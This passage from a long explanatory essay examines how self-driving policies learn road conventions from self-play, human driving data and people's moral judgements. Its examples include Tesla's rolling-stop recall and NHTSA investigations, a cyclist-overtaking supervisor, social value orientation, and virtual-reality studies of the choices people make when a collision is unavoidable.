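This improved the driving. On 80 difficult scenes, some with jaywalking pedestrians, the policy scored 67.5, compared with 54.2 for one trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On a broader set of 335 scenes, the gain was smaller, from 66.7 to 70.1. These scores do not include a yielding rate, and Chang and colleagues warn that richer conventions about right of way may not emerge from self-play.

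The junction example suggests why. If cars usually drive on, pedestrians learn to wait, and if pedestrians usually step out, cars learn to stop. Both habits avoid collisions, so either could last. Which one develops may depend on the sizes of the penalties. In *SHRED*, a car loses roughly 4 to 8 points for hitting a pedestrian, while the pedestrian loses only 0.5 to 2. This gives the car more reason to be careful than the pedestrian, the reverse of a real street, where the pedestrian gets hurt.

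So cars trained in a richer simulation could well yield more often. But they would have learned to yield because pedestrians might step out, so an old man who always waits for a clear road would benefit least.

### What half an hour of human driving adds

Human examples can supply some of the missing conventions, and self-play may need surprisingly few of them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained an imitation policy, τ, on 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a new policy, π, by self-play, with a reward of 1 point for reaching the destination and a penalty of 1 point for a collision or leaving the road. Training minimised this sum:

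self-play loss + λ × average D(τ ‖ π)

D measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the imitation policy's in the same situation, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty discourages the new policy from departing from human habits but doesn't prevent it.

The researchers tested the policy among replayed recordings of human road users. It caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for self-play alone. It also drove less hurriedly, taking an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8. Cornelisse and colleagues report that it kept longer gaps and yielded more at intersections, but they base this on watching videos and give no count.

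These results suggest that self-play can teach a policy most of what it needs to avoid collisions, while human data adds pace and convention. They provide less evidence about how the policy would treat pedestrians. Half an hour of driving probably includes few encounters with someone waiting at a crossing, and if the recorded drivers mostly drove past, the new policy would be even more likely to do the same.

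## Rolling stops at Tesla: when habit and law differ

Recordings of human drivers can teach a policy conventions that self-play does not determine, but those conventions do not always match the law. American states require drivers to stop completely at a stop sign, but many drivers slow down, look and carry on, which is called a rolling stop. Tesla has faced this problem twice, first when its engineers wrote rolling stops into the software and again when it trained a network on video of people driving.

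### The 2022 recall

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Beta), or FSD Beta, was a driver-assistance system that steered, accelerated and braked, but the person in the driver's seat had to supervise it and remained responsible. On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent a small group of test users an update that let the car roll through some stop signs.

Tesla's filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists the conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have enabled the function in the profile settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop, where every road into the junction has a stop sign, at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h). All of those roads needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also needed a clear enough view and must have detected no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby. If any condition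 failed, the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla's engineers chose the rolling stop and specified when it should happen, so the car had not learned it by imitating drivers. Drivers had to opt in through a mode called "Assertive", according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal.

The number of cars with FSD Beta grew from a few thousand in late September 2021 to nearly 60,000 in January 2022. Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles after meeting NHTSA twice that month, though its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* calls the recall proactive. A software update due in early February would disable the rolling-stop function, so owners did not have to visit a workshop. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the function.

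### Is it dangerous to roll through an empty junction?

Tesla acknowledged in its filing that entering an all-way stop without stopping "may increase the risk of collision", but did not estimate by how much. NHTSA told Reuters that the law against selling unreasonably dangerous vehicles covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians.

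The filing is less reassuring than Musk's account on both points. The car could roll at up to 5.6 mph, almost three times the speed he gave. The conditions also ruled out moving cars but not stopped ones. Read literally, they would have let a Tesla roll through while a driver who had arrived first waited at another stop line.

Brad Templeton (2022), who writes about self-driving cars for Forbes, argued in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* that the recall was poor regulation. He thinks of safety as the level of risk over a large amount of driving, and he considers rolling stops at deserted junctions safe. He points out that many countries rarely use stop signs and instead use roundabouts or yield signs, which let drivers continue without stopping if the way is clear. He says these countries have better safety records than the United States.

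This comparison shows that drivers can safely roll through junctions designed for it. It is weaker evidence about American stop signs, because those countries differ in many other ways, and engineers may have put some stop signs where drivers cannot see far along the other road. Drivers at an all-way stop also expect one another to stop and use the stops to work out who goes first.

Templeton adds that a car moving at the permitted 5.6 mph can stop in 1.1 feet, or about 34 cm. That figure is roughly right for emergency braking on a dry road but leaves out reaction time. At that speed, a car travels 2.5 metres in the second that a supervising driver might need to react.

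The software would normally react sooner if it had detected the pedestrian. But if the cameras miss a child at the kerb, the software treats the junction as empty and rolls through when the child most needs the car to stop. A car that always stops gives its cameras and its driver another chance to detect the child. Templeton accepts that a total failure of perception could lead to a collision if the driver is not paying attention, but replies that this is true wherever someone uses the system.

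His other objection concerns NHTSA's authority, since the agency had not previously stopped companies from selling cars that could break traffic laws, such as cars with a cruise control that drivers can set to 100 mph. An ordinary car will also drive through a stop sign if nobody presses the brake, but the driver decides to break the law each time. One commenter on Templeton's article quotes the safety analyst Philip Koopman as saying that Tesla took this decision away from drivers, who did not know exactly what the mode would do but would be liable if the car hit someone.

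Templeton agrees that many users did not know the car could roll. He thinks this matters little, because the prototype did far more dangerous things by accident. He is probably right that rolling stops added little to the total risk. But the benefit was also small, even when weighed against a small risk to people who had not agreed to it. With gentle braking and acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, passing through at 5.6 mph instead of stopping saves just over a second, plus whatever time the car would have stood still.

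### From written rules to drivers' video

When Tesla introduced rolling stops, its software detected lanes, signals and other road users, then applied rules that engineers had written by hand. *Cars that learn from humans*, an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes hundreds of thousands of lines of code for situations such as red lights and junctions. Tesla removed the rolling-stop function, but in February 2023 it recalled 362,758 vehicles over problems that included the system's behaviour at stop signs, yellow lights and changes in the speed limit (Fortune, 2023).

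Version 12 replaced most of the written rules with a network trained on video of people driving. Musk demonstrated it in a livestream in August 2023. He claimed that the previous version had more than 300,000 lines of code for explicit control and that the new one had almost none (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). It had no line of code for stopping at stop signs or giving cyclists room. When the car moved around a cyclist, Musk explained, "It is just doing what people do" (quoted by EV A2Z).

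The car also rolled through a stop sign, as people do. It slowed down, crossed the painted stop line and continued without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was in the car with Musk, cited data Tesla had analysed and said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. People often credit this figure to Musk. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how Tesla defined a stop or which junctions it counted.

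Suppose the figure is right and the network cannot tell which drivers are about to stop. As in the Milwaukee example, a policy would then stop completely once in 200 times, or never if it always took the likeliest action. Developers could count each full stop w times during training, which changes the learned frequency to:

0.005w / (0.005w + 0.995)

The policy is more likely to stop than to roll only when w is above 199. For it to stop 99% of the time, w must be about 19,700. The developers could instead discard every recording of a rolling stop, but they would lose 199 of every 200 recorded approaches to a stop sign, including any in which the driver slowed early for a pedestrian. A real network plans a continuous path, so these numbers only illustrate how strongly the developers would have to override the habit.

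Musk said Tesla had specially trained the network to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. The car's behaviour in the livestream suggests this training had not fully worked by then. Teslarati, citing Isaacson's book, reports that federal officials were studying whether to allow self-driving cars to copy human habits such as creeping at stop signs.

Tesla also selected its training examples. Greenspun (2023) quotes the biography, in which the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff says the company used human driving only "when they handled a situation well". People graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". This replaces habit with a passenger's judgement. A passenger may notice harsh braking but miss a pedestrian left waiting at the kerb. Few passengers would lower a driver's rating for rolling slowly through an empty junction, which may be one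 reason Tesla had to train for full stops separately.

Tesla has since defended some departures from the law. *Article 39*, its submission seeking European approval for the system, now called FSD (Supervised), describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". In it, Tesla asks regulators to let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. In 708 randomly chosen samples where the car was over the limit, Tesla reports that it drove no faster than the median speed of nearby traffic in 98% of "high-speed cases". Because this comparison uses other drivers' habits as the standard, it is evidence that the car fits in with traffic, but it does not show that the speed was safe for somebody trying to cross the road.

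The same submission reports pass rates of 99.7% at pedestrian crossings and 99.9% for yielding to cyclists on fixed routes in six European cities. Tesla ran these tests itself, so they are weaker evidence than independent tests. Still, they suggest that a network trained largely on human driving can yield far more often than the drivers in Milwaukee did.

### Federal investigations since 2025

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of investigation, covering about 2.88 million vehicles (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). NHTSA had counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths.

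Most of the reports concerned cars that ran red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Six described crashes in which a car drove into a junction against a red light and hit another vehicle. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car seemed to have stopped completely before setting off again. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem.

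Copying drivers' habits is an unlikely explanation for these incidents, since few people stop at a red light and then deliberately drive through cross traffic. The network may have misread the signal or learned the wrong cue for setting off, much as a policy can learn to brake when a dashboard light comes on. NHTSA has not identified a cause. Engineers had written the conditions for rolling stops, so the 2022 filing could list them exactly, but nobody can read a similar list from a network trained on video.

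In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent in December, NHTSA cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports, and asks Tesla to explain how the system handles traffic lights and stop signs, what warnings it gives, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for part of the answer to 23 February. As of October 2026, the agency does not appear to have closed the investigation, moved it to the next stage or obtained a recall from it, so it has published allegations rather than findings. NHTSA has announced that a separate investigation, into how the system performs in glare and other poor visibility, has moved to engineering analysis, a more advanced stage.

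In a newer case, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which use an automated driving system rather than driver assistance, speed in school zones. The petition relies on three videos, and NHTSA lists four incidents and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate, and UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) gives the deadline for that decision as around 21 January 2027. School zones have lower limits because drivers' usual speed is too fast near children, so matching the speed of traffic would be a poor excuse if the allegation is correct.

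### Crossing a line for a cyclist

Breaking a traffic rule can seem considerate. Suppose a driver comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line. Squeezing past without crossing the line obeys that rule but frightens the cyclist and leaves no room for a wobble. If the road ahead is clear, the driver can cross the line and leave plenty of space, which most people would probably call more considerate.

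But the driver could also stay behind the cyclist. Crossing the line is clearly better for the cyclist than squeezing past, but compared with waiting, it mainly saves the driver time. It may also spare the cyclist the stress of being followed closely for a long time, though the driver could do that by dropping back. So the case for breaking the rule depends partly on how long the driver would otherwise have to wait, and on whether anyone might be coming the other way.

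Suryana and colleagues built their supervision framework for this situation. Its scores for the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver each stay at 1 until the car passes a set limit, and then fall as:

score = e^(−0.2x)

Here x is the number of metres or seconds beyond the limit. The printed formula for the cyclist's safety has the opposite sign, evidently by mistake, since the text describes a score that falls as the car gets closer. A score drops below the 0.7 threshold when x reaches about 1.8, which gives the values in the last column.

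| Score | Starts to fall when | Drops below 0.7 when |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The car crosses the centre line | It is about 1.8 m over |
| Cyclist's safety | The car is within 8 m | It is within about 6.2 m |
| Cyclist's comfort | The car has spent 5 s within 8 m | It has spent about 6.8 s there |
| Driver | The car has spent 10 s within 12 m | It has spent about 11.8 s there |

The framework multiplies the cyclist's two scores together and checks everyone's scores at each time step. The planner normally puts a high penalty on the oncoming lane, treating it almost like an obstacle. When a low score makes the car replan, the planner can lower that penalty, so a path that crosses the line becomes available.

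Suryana and colleagues tested this in one simulated scene. Without the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist all the way, repeatedly slowing and speeding up, and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below the threshold after 11.5 seconds. The car then crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist, moved back and finished in 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped while the car was overtaking, then returned to 1.

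The driver's lost time, rather than the cyclist's comfort, therefore triggered the manoeuvre. The formulas also reward leaving more room only slightly. Passing 1 metre from the cyclist gives a safety score of about 0.25, and passing at 2 metres gives about 0.30, although the difference would matter a great deal to the cyclist. If the car stayed more than 12 metres behind, every score would remain at 1 however long the driver waited, because the driver's score counts only time spent close to the cyclist.

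Better formulas could fix these problems, and Suryana and colleagues suggest learning the thresholds from human data. A harder problem is that the framework detects conflicts between people's reasons but doesn't determine whose should prevail. The researchers leave that to future work and note that a threshold cannot capture how a driver judges whether it is safe to pass with traffic approaching. The framework does record whose score made the car replan, which a developer would need to know before deciding whether an exception was justified.

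### Separating shortcuts from considerate exceptions

Tesla's software made rolling stops only when no other people were nearby, whereas a human driver crosses the center line to give a cyclist room. A developer could distinguish these two kinds of rule-breaking by replaying each breach in simulation with the other road user removed. If the car still breaks the rule, as it would with a rolling stop, it was not doing so for that person's sake.

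Passing the test would not be enough, because an impatient driver also crosses the line only when there is somebody to overtake. The developer should therefore compare the breach with each lawful alternative, including waiting further back, and check who benefits. By that comparison, the overtaking in Suryana and colleagues' simulation looks mostly like a shortcut for the driver, though the cyclist may have benefited too. Crossing the line would be a considerate exception if, for example, a cyclist had just swerved around a pothole and braking alone would not have left the car enough room.

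A shortcut may still be harmless. The developer could check by testing the policy with an oncoming car or a pedestrian whom the cameras detect late, and measuring how much more harm breaking the rule causes than obeying it. A policy that crosses a centre line should stop doing so when an oncoming car appears. One that rolls through a junction should be tested with a child hidden from its cameras, since the written conditions already cover any child they can detect.

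Even if the added risk turned out to be tiny, the developer should not decide alone that it was acceptable, because the company's customers get the benefit while some of the risk falls on people outside the car. Koopman, in the remarks quoted under Templeton's article, says Tesla should have raised rolling stops with NHTSA first, then lobbied for a rule change if it needed one.

The same distinction applies to choosing recordings for a network to imitate. A driver who rolls through an empty junction and one who crosses a line to avoid a swerving cyclist both break a traffic rule smoothly and without a crash. A grader looking for five-star driving might approve both recordings, so the developer would also have to ask graders whether the driver broke the rule to make room for someone else.

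## Inferring how much drivers care about others

A recording can show that a driver crossed the centre line near a cyclist, but not whether the driver did it for the cyclist's sake. Some researchers try to infer this from the driver's movements by estimating how much weight the driver must have given to someone else's interests.

### Regard for others as an angle

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and somebody else. They write it as an angle, φ, which sets the weights in a driver's utility:

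utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other person's reward

At 0° the driver counts only their own reward, at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. A driver with a negative angle gains from the other person's loss. In the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial (near 45°) and about 40% are individualistic (near 0°).

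Suppose that yielding at a crossing lowers the driver's reward by 2 units and raises the pedestrian's by 5. The driver yields if 5 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, which requires tan φ to be above 0.4, or φ to be above about 22°. A driver with a φ of 10° would keep going, while one with a φ of 45° would yield.

A single encounter therefore shows only which side of 22° the driver is on. If the same driver later fails to yield when yielding would mean losing 4 units for the same benefit, φ must also be below about 39°. These limits depend on the assumed rewards. If it is raining and the pedestrian would gain 10 units from crossing, the first threshold falls to about 11°.

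### Estimating the angle during a merge

On the road, the system predicts the path another driver would take at each of several candidate angles, and treats an angle as more likely the more closely its predicted path matches what the driver does. Each driver's best path depends on the other's, so the system looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. It updates its estimate of the angle as the cars move.

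Schwarting and colleagues tested the method on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The table shows the squared error in predicted position, relative to the simplest model.

| How the model treats drivers | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Each treats other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.0 |
| They respond to one another, but all are selfish | 0.947 |
| Each has one best-fitting angle for the whole merge | 0.821 |
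| Each has an angle that the system updates during the merge | 0.753 |

The paper's headline figure, a 25% reduction in error, comes from the last row. About a fifth of that reduction came from letting drivers respond to one another, and the rest from the angle. Because the measure squares each error, the typical distance between predicted and actual positions fell by only about 13%.

In one merge, a highway driver at first left too small a gap for the merging car, and the system estimated an angle near 0°. Three seconds later the driver dropped back and the estimate rose. Once the merging car was in, the driver closed the gap and the estimate fell. A person's character presumably does not change twice in a few seconds, so the angle better describes the driver's behavior at that moment. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than those already on the highway, perhaps because they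 were running out of lane.

The paper only simulated its left turns. The autonomous car waited while two selfish drivers passed, then turned in front of a third who slowed down. The researchers assigned the drivers' angles themselves, so this shows that the planner can use such information, but not that human drivers reveal it at junctions.

### Where the rewards come from

The angle is meaningless without the two rewards it weighs, and researchers estimate those by inverse reinforcement learning. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, describe the procedure for lane changes. They first chose features that drivers probably care about, including speed relative to the limit, smoothness, distance from the target lane and closeness to other cars. The cost of a path is a weighted sum of these features. They then assumed that drivers are more likely to take paths with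 lower costs:

P(path) = e^(−cost of path) / Σ e^(−cost of each possible path)

Finally, they adjusted the weights to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. Calculating these probabilities exactly would require summing over every path a car might take, which is infeasible, so they approximated the sum using paths close to the recorded one.

This version, called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, allows for drivers who do not always choose the best option. If a driver can only yield or drive on, the probability of yielding is 1 / (1 + e^(−U)), where U is the utility of yielding minus that of driving on. In the crossing example, U is 5 sin φ − 2 cos φ.

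Applying the method to the Gainesville counts would suggest that drivers came to care much more about pedestrians. At the enforced crossings, drivers yielded 31.5% of the time before the police campaign, which implies an angle of about 13.5°, and 77.5% of the time in late 2014, which implies about 35°.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Fear of tickets could also explain the Gainesville figures, without any increase in drivers' regard for pedestrians. If that regard stayed at 13.5°, but the fear of a ticket cancelled out the 2 units that drivers lose by yielding, the formula predicts a yielding rate of about 76%, almost the same as before.

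This ambiguity is a general problem for inverse reinforcement learning. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the extreme example of a reward of zero for everything, which fits any driver because it makes every possible behaviour equally good. The maximum-entropy version avoids that answer, because under it a driver with no preferences would drive at random, but it still cannot distinguish between two motives that lead to the same action.

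Self-interest and concern for others are especially hard to separate in driving. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that avoiding a collision benefits both parties, so it does not clearly belong to either the driver's reward or the other person's. Describing a driver's concern for others with a single angle also hides differences between inconsiderate drivers. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) notes that a selfish driver, who cares about their own safety, can have the same angle as a reckless driver, who does not care about anyone's safety, including their own.

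The motives become visible when the situation changes. The table shows what a driver with only one motive would do.

| Situation | Concern for others | Fear of liability | Wish to spare the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps onto a marked crossing | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Pedestrian waits at the kerb, and the law does not require stopping | Brakes | Drives on | Drives on |
| Red light with a camera at an empty junction | Drives on | Brakes | Drives on |
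| Empty shopping trolley rolls into the road | Drives on | Drives on | Brakes |

If the recordings contain only the first situation, the estimated reward could produce any of these patterns elsewhere. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the stronger result that two rewards can be indistinguishable in training and still differ by any amount in situations where an action has different consequences than it had in training, such as braking on ice.

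More varied observations make it easier to infer drivers' rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that identifying a reward requires at least two experts who share it and act in sufficiently different environments. For drivers, that might mean comparing how they treat the same pedestrian with and without a camera nearby. But two drivers may not share a reward, and recordings from public roads rarely offer such a controlled comparison.

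People may yield without any regard for others. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with a real vehicle, in which a version of the game of chicken could explain when pedestrians gave way. In that game, each side wants to go first but wants even more to avoid a crash. A system that treated all yielding as considerate would misclassify these pedestrians' caution as altruism.

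### Courteous and altruistic cars

An estimate of another driver's angle can help predict what that driver will do, even if it is wrong about the driver's motive. *SocialTraj* (2025), for example, uses social value orientation to forecast other vehicles' paths. Choosing the autonomous vehicle's own angle means deciding how it should treat people, and that angle need not match the ones it estimates for other drivers. A car can predict that the driver behind it is selfish and still give a pedestrian's time the same weight as its passenger's.

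Schwarting and colleagues use the angle for both purposes. They say it may be desirable to make an autonomous car prosocial, but they also suggest that it could become more competitive when merging, to match what was found in human drivers.

Sun and colleagues instead gave the car a penalty for inconveniencing a human driver:

courtesy penalty = λ × max(0, human's cost − human's cost in the alternative)

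The car gets no reward for making the human better off than in the alternative, and λ sets the penalty for making them worse off. In simulation, a car with a larger λ left a bigger gap when it merged and waited for an oncoming driver before turning left.

The researchers compared the car's behavior with three alternatives: the car is not there, the car does everything it can to help, or the car keeps doing what it was doing. When a human driver wanted to turn right into the car's path, the car gave way under the first two and went first under the third. The choice of alternative would matter just as much at a pedestrian crossing. If the car were not there, a waiting pedestrian could cross at once, so driving past counts as an inconvenience. If the car would otherwise have kept its speed, the pedestrian would have waited anyway, so driving past does not count as discourteous.

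Sun and colleagues also used courtesy to explain human driving. They fitted two cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes, one with the courtesy penalty and one without, and tested both on 53 others. The one with the penalty produced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This suggests drivers behave as though they care about inconveniencing others, although someone who leaves a gap to avoid being hit from behind would look much the same.

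*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), by Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, is a better source for measured benefits and drawbacks. They trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning, with a reward that gave some weight to other vehicles' progress and a large bonus when a waiting vehicle merged onto the highway. A vehicle that could not merge hit a barrier at the end of the ramp.

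| Measure | One altruistic autonomous car | All autonomous cars altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Failed merges | 74.4% | 12.2% |
| Runs with a crash | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| Average distance travelled | 268.5 m | 334.4 m |

To help, one car slowed down and changed lanes to open a gap, which delayed the traffic behind it, while others accelerated out of the way, using more energy. Even so, both human-driven and autonomous vehicles travelled further on average than when the autonomous cars were selfish.

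The size of the benefit is partly due to the study's design. Toghi and colleagues deliberately chose scenes in which the merging vehicle needed several cars to cooperate, and they used formulas to simulate the human drivers. The result for a single altruistic car is discouraging for a company with only a few vehicles on the road, but a pedestrian at a quiet crossing may need only one car to stop.

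### Pedestrians and cars in a keyboard game

More recent work applies the angle to pedestrians. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, had 96 people play a computer game in which one player controlled a car and another a pedestrian on crossing paths. Each player started with 50 points and lost some by speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross won another 50. A collision wiped out both scores and took 100 points from the driver and 150 from the pedestrian.

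In 3,456 games between people, encounters went most smoothly when the two players' angles quickly came to add up to about 90°, with one player going and the other letting them go first. A sum below 90° meant both were pushing ahead, and a sum above 90° meant both were holding back.

Yang and colleagues gave a large language model an instruction based on this pattern, along with two others: make the outcome easy to predict, and recognise which side has the advantage. Language models respond too slowly for the game, so the team trained a small, fast policy to copy the model's decisions. When this policy played with people, the combined score was 43% higher than when two people played together. It was only 12% higher than with a policy instructed only to put avoiding collisions ahead of going first, so caution alone accounts for much of the improvement.

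Policies trained to imitate the human games scored lower when they played one another. The policy trained only on the smoothest games did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because it had never seen players recover from a bad start. *ChauffeurNet* reports the same problem with training on recordings of good driving.

The game is weaker evidence about regard for pedestrians. Yang and colleagues calculate the angle mainly from the players' speeds, so a pedestrian who hangs back out of fear counts as altruistic. The sum also comes to 90° whichever player gives way. From equal starting positions, the car tended to go first, which the researchers attribute to the pedestrian's larger collision penalty. Their third instruction treats that advantage as something to respect. A car that followed it on a real street could take priority because the pedestrian has more to lose, which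 is nearly the opposite of moral sensitivity. The players' pay also depended on how their scores ranked, which may have made them more competitive than they would be on the road.

### Who should choose the angle?

Even with a perfect estimate of drivers' regard for others, a developer would still have to decide how much regard to build into a car. If most Milwaukee drivers turned out to be at 5°, someone could still reasonably think that cars ought to be at 45°. Sun and colleagues accept this point, warning that inverse reinforcement learning may produce a good model of human drivers, but "that might not be what we want the car to optimize for".

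Testing many angles and keeping the best does not avoid the choice. Toghi and colleagues did this and found that neither complete selfishness nor complete altruism worked best, but their score counted only crashes and failed merges, weighted equally, and left out the delay to the cars that made room. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared several courtesy strategies in moderate and heavy traffic. At the same level of courtesy, the strategy it calls egoism did better than altruism on mobility and fairness but worse on safety. Which is preferable depends on how much each of those things matters, which driving data cannot determine.

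*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey in which participants were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. This suggests that people may want more regard for others than an estimate from traffic would give, though how a car should weigh physical risks is a further question.

The best defence of observed values is that they show what other road users expect. A car that stops unexpectedly can cause a crash even when stopping is justified. Schwarting and colleagues define socially compliant driving as behaving predictably. They cite an analysis of California crashes involving autonomous vehicles, which found that human drivers had rear-ended the autonomous vehicle in 57% of cases, often because it did something they did not anticipate.

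This is a good argument for estimating other people's angles, but a weaker one for copying them. A pedestrian in Milwaukee may expect drivers not to stop, and a car that drives past would meet that expectation. Expectations also change, as they probably did in Gainesville once most drivers yielded. A developer can choose a higher angle for the car and use other people's observed angles to decide how it should yield. If the driver behind is unlikely to expect a stop, the car should start braking earlier and more gently.

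## Training on what people say is right

Drivers' behaviour cannot show how much a car ought to consider other people, so some researchers ask people what they think is right. They collect choices or ratings about traffic situations, fit a model that predicts the answers, and use the model's scores to guide or train a car. Early work dealt mostly with forced choices, but more recent studies cover ordinary driving.

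### A value for every obstacle

*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at Osnabrück University in Germany in which 105 people drove a virtual car. Fog hid the suburban road ahead until two obstacles appeared, one in each lane. Participants could change lanes with the arrow keys until about 15 metres before impact, but they could not brake. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, and people of different ages and groups, though sometimes one lane was empty. Each person made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second. These choices are closer to hurried moral judgements than to driving habits, because drivers have no practice choosing between obstacles such as a boy and a goat.

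The researchers' main model gives each obstacle a single number, its "value of life". Leaving out small adjustments for the lanes, the chance that a driver spares A and hits B is:

P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(value of A − value of B)))

When participants had four seconds to decide, the fitted values were 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man, which gives a 65.5% chance of sparing the boy. The team compared this model with two others. One had a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs, so it could represent inconsistent preferences, such as sparing a goat over a boar, a boar over a deer, and a deer over a goat. The other had one value for each category: empty lane, object, animal, person or group.

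| Model | Numbers to fit | Correct predictions, 4 seconds | Correct predictions, 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate number for each pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value per obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value per category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The most detailed model did worst because it had only about six examples of each pair at each speed, so it partly fitted noise. Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that simple value-of-life models describe such decisions well enough to be a viable basis for real cars.

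The 91% figure makes the case look stronger than it is. Many of the choices were easy, such as a person against an object, and a model that gave each individual the same value did almost as well as one that valued them separately, so the accuracy is little guide to how people choose between one person and another. The team also pooled everyone's answers and removed three participants whose choices went against the model more than half the time. Including them would probably lower the accuracy by only a point or two, but removing people for disagreeing with the model makes the result a poor measure of how widely people agree.

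Time pressure made the choices less consistent. When one lane was empty, participants hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of trials with four seconds to decide and 12.0% with one second. The range of the fitted values also shrank by about half. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether participants' preferences had weakened or whether they had made more errors in entering their choices.

Wrong key presses alone could explain much of the change. Suppose every driver wants to spare a pedestrian and hit nothing. If 2.8% of them press the wrong key, the model fits a difference in value of ln(97.2/2.8), or about 3.5. If 12% do, the difference falls to ln(88/12), or about 2.0, even though the drivers care just as much about the pedestrian. The researchers see the errors as a reason to let algorithms decide when time is short, but the errors are also a reason not to train those algorithms on split-second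 choices.

### Whether snap choices should guide a car

In a commentary that shares the study's title, *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Keeling (2017) objected that how people choose in a collision does not show how a car ought to choose. Drivers in an emergency cannot think clearly, but the engineers who program a car have plenty of time to think. Keeling would start instead from a moral theory, such as utilitarianism (choosing the best overall outcome) or contractualism (following principles that people could reasonably accept).

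Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) replied in *Response* that they did not want cars to copy people unreflectively. They pointed out that moral theories conflict and rarely supply numbers. Under utilitarianism, a car might even steer towards a cyclist wearing a helmet because the helmet offers some protection. Developers could take initial values from recorded choices, then adjust them to fit the law or a moral theory. The researchers also cited the consistency of the four-second choices as evidence that people had not stopped thinking.

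Consistency is weak evidence that people's choices are right, because people can agree and still be wrong. Most drivers in Milwaukee, for example, consistently drove past waiting pedestrians. Keeling is right that the choices have no moral authority of their own, but developers could still use them as a starting point. They would need some other basis for deciding which values to adjust.

Another difficulty is that people may not do what they say is right. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers, including several on the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five. In one experiment, 70% of participants pushed the person in virtual reality, but only 20% endorsed doing so in a survey. In another, the gap was much smaller, at 54% and 41%.

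The gap seems smaller still in traffic dilemmas. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared written descriptions with realistic scenes in two studies, with 85 and 93 participants. Choices were broadly similar in every format. Participants spared children about 90% of the time, older people about 10% and women about 60%. The main exception was that participants in the second study valued older pedestrians more in the realistic scenes than in the written ones.

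Simulated driving is not real driving, and when drivers act differently from how they say they should, that does not always discredit their judgement. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility and often hit five pedestrians even when the alternative path was clear. The drivers presumably did not want to hit them, and when reactions fail like this, a considered answer is better evidence of a driver's values than the crash.

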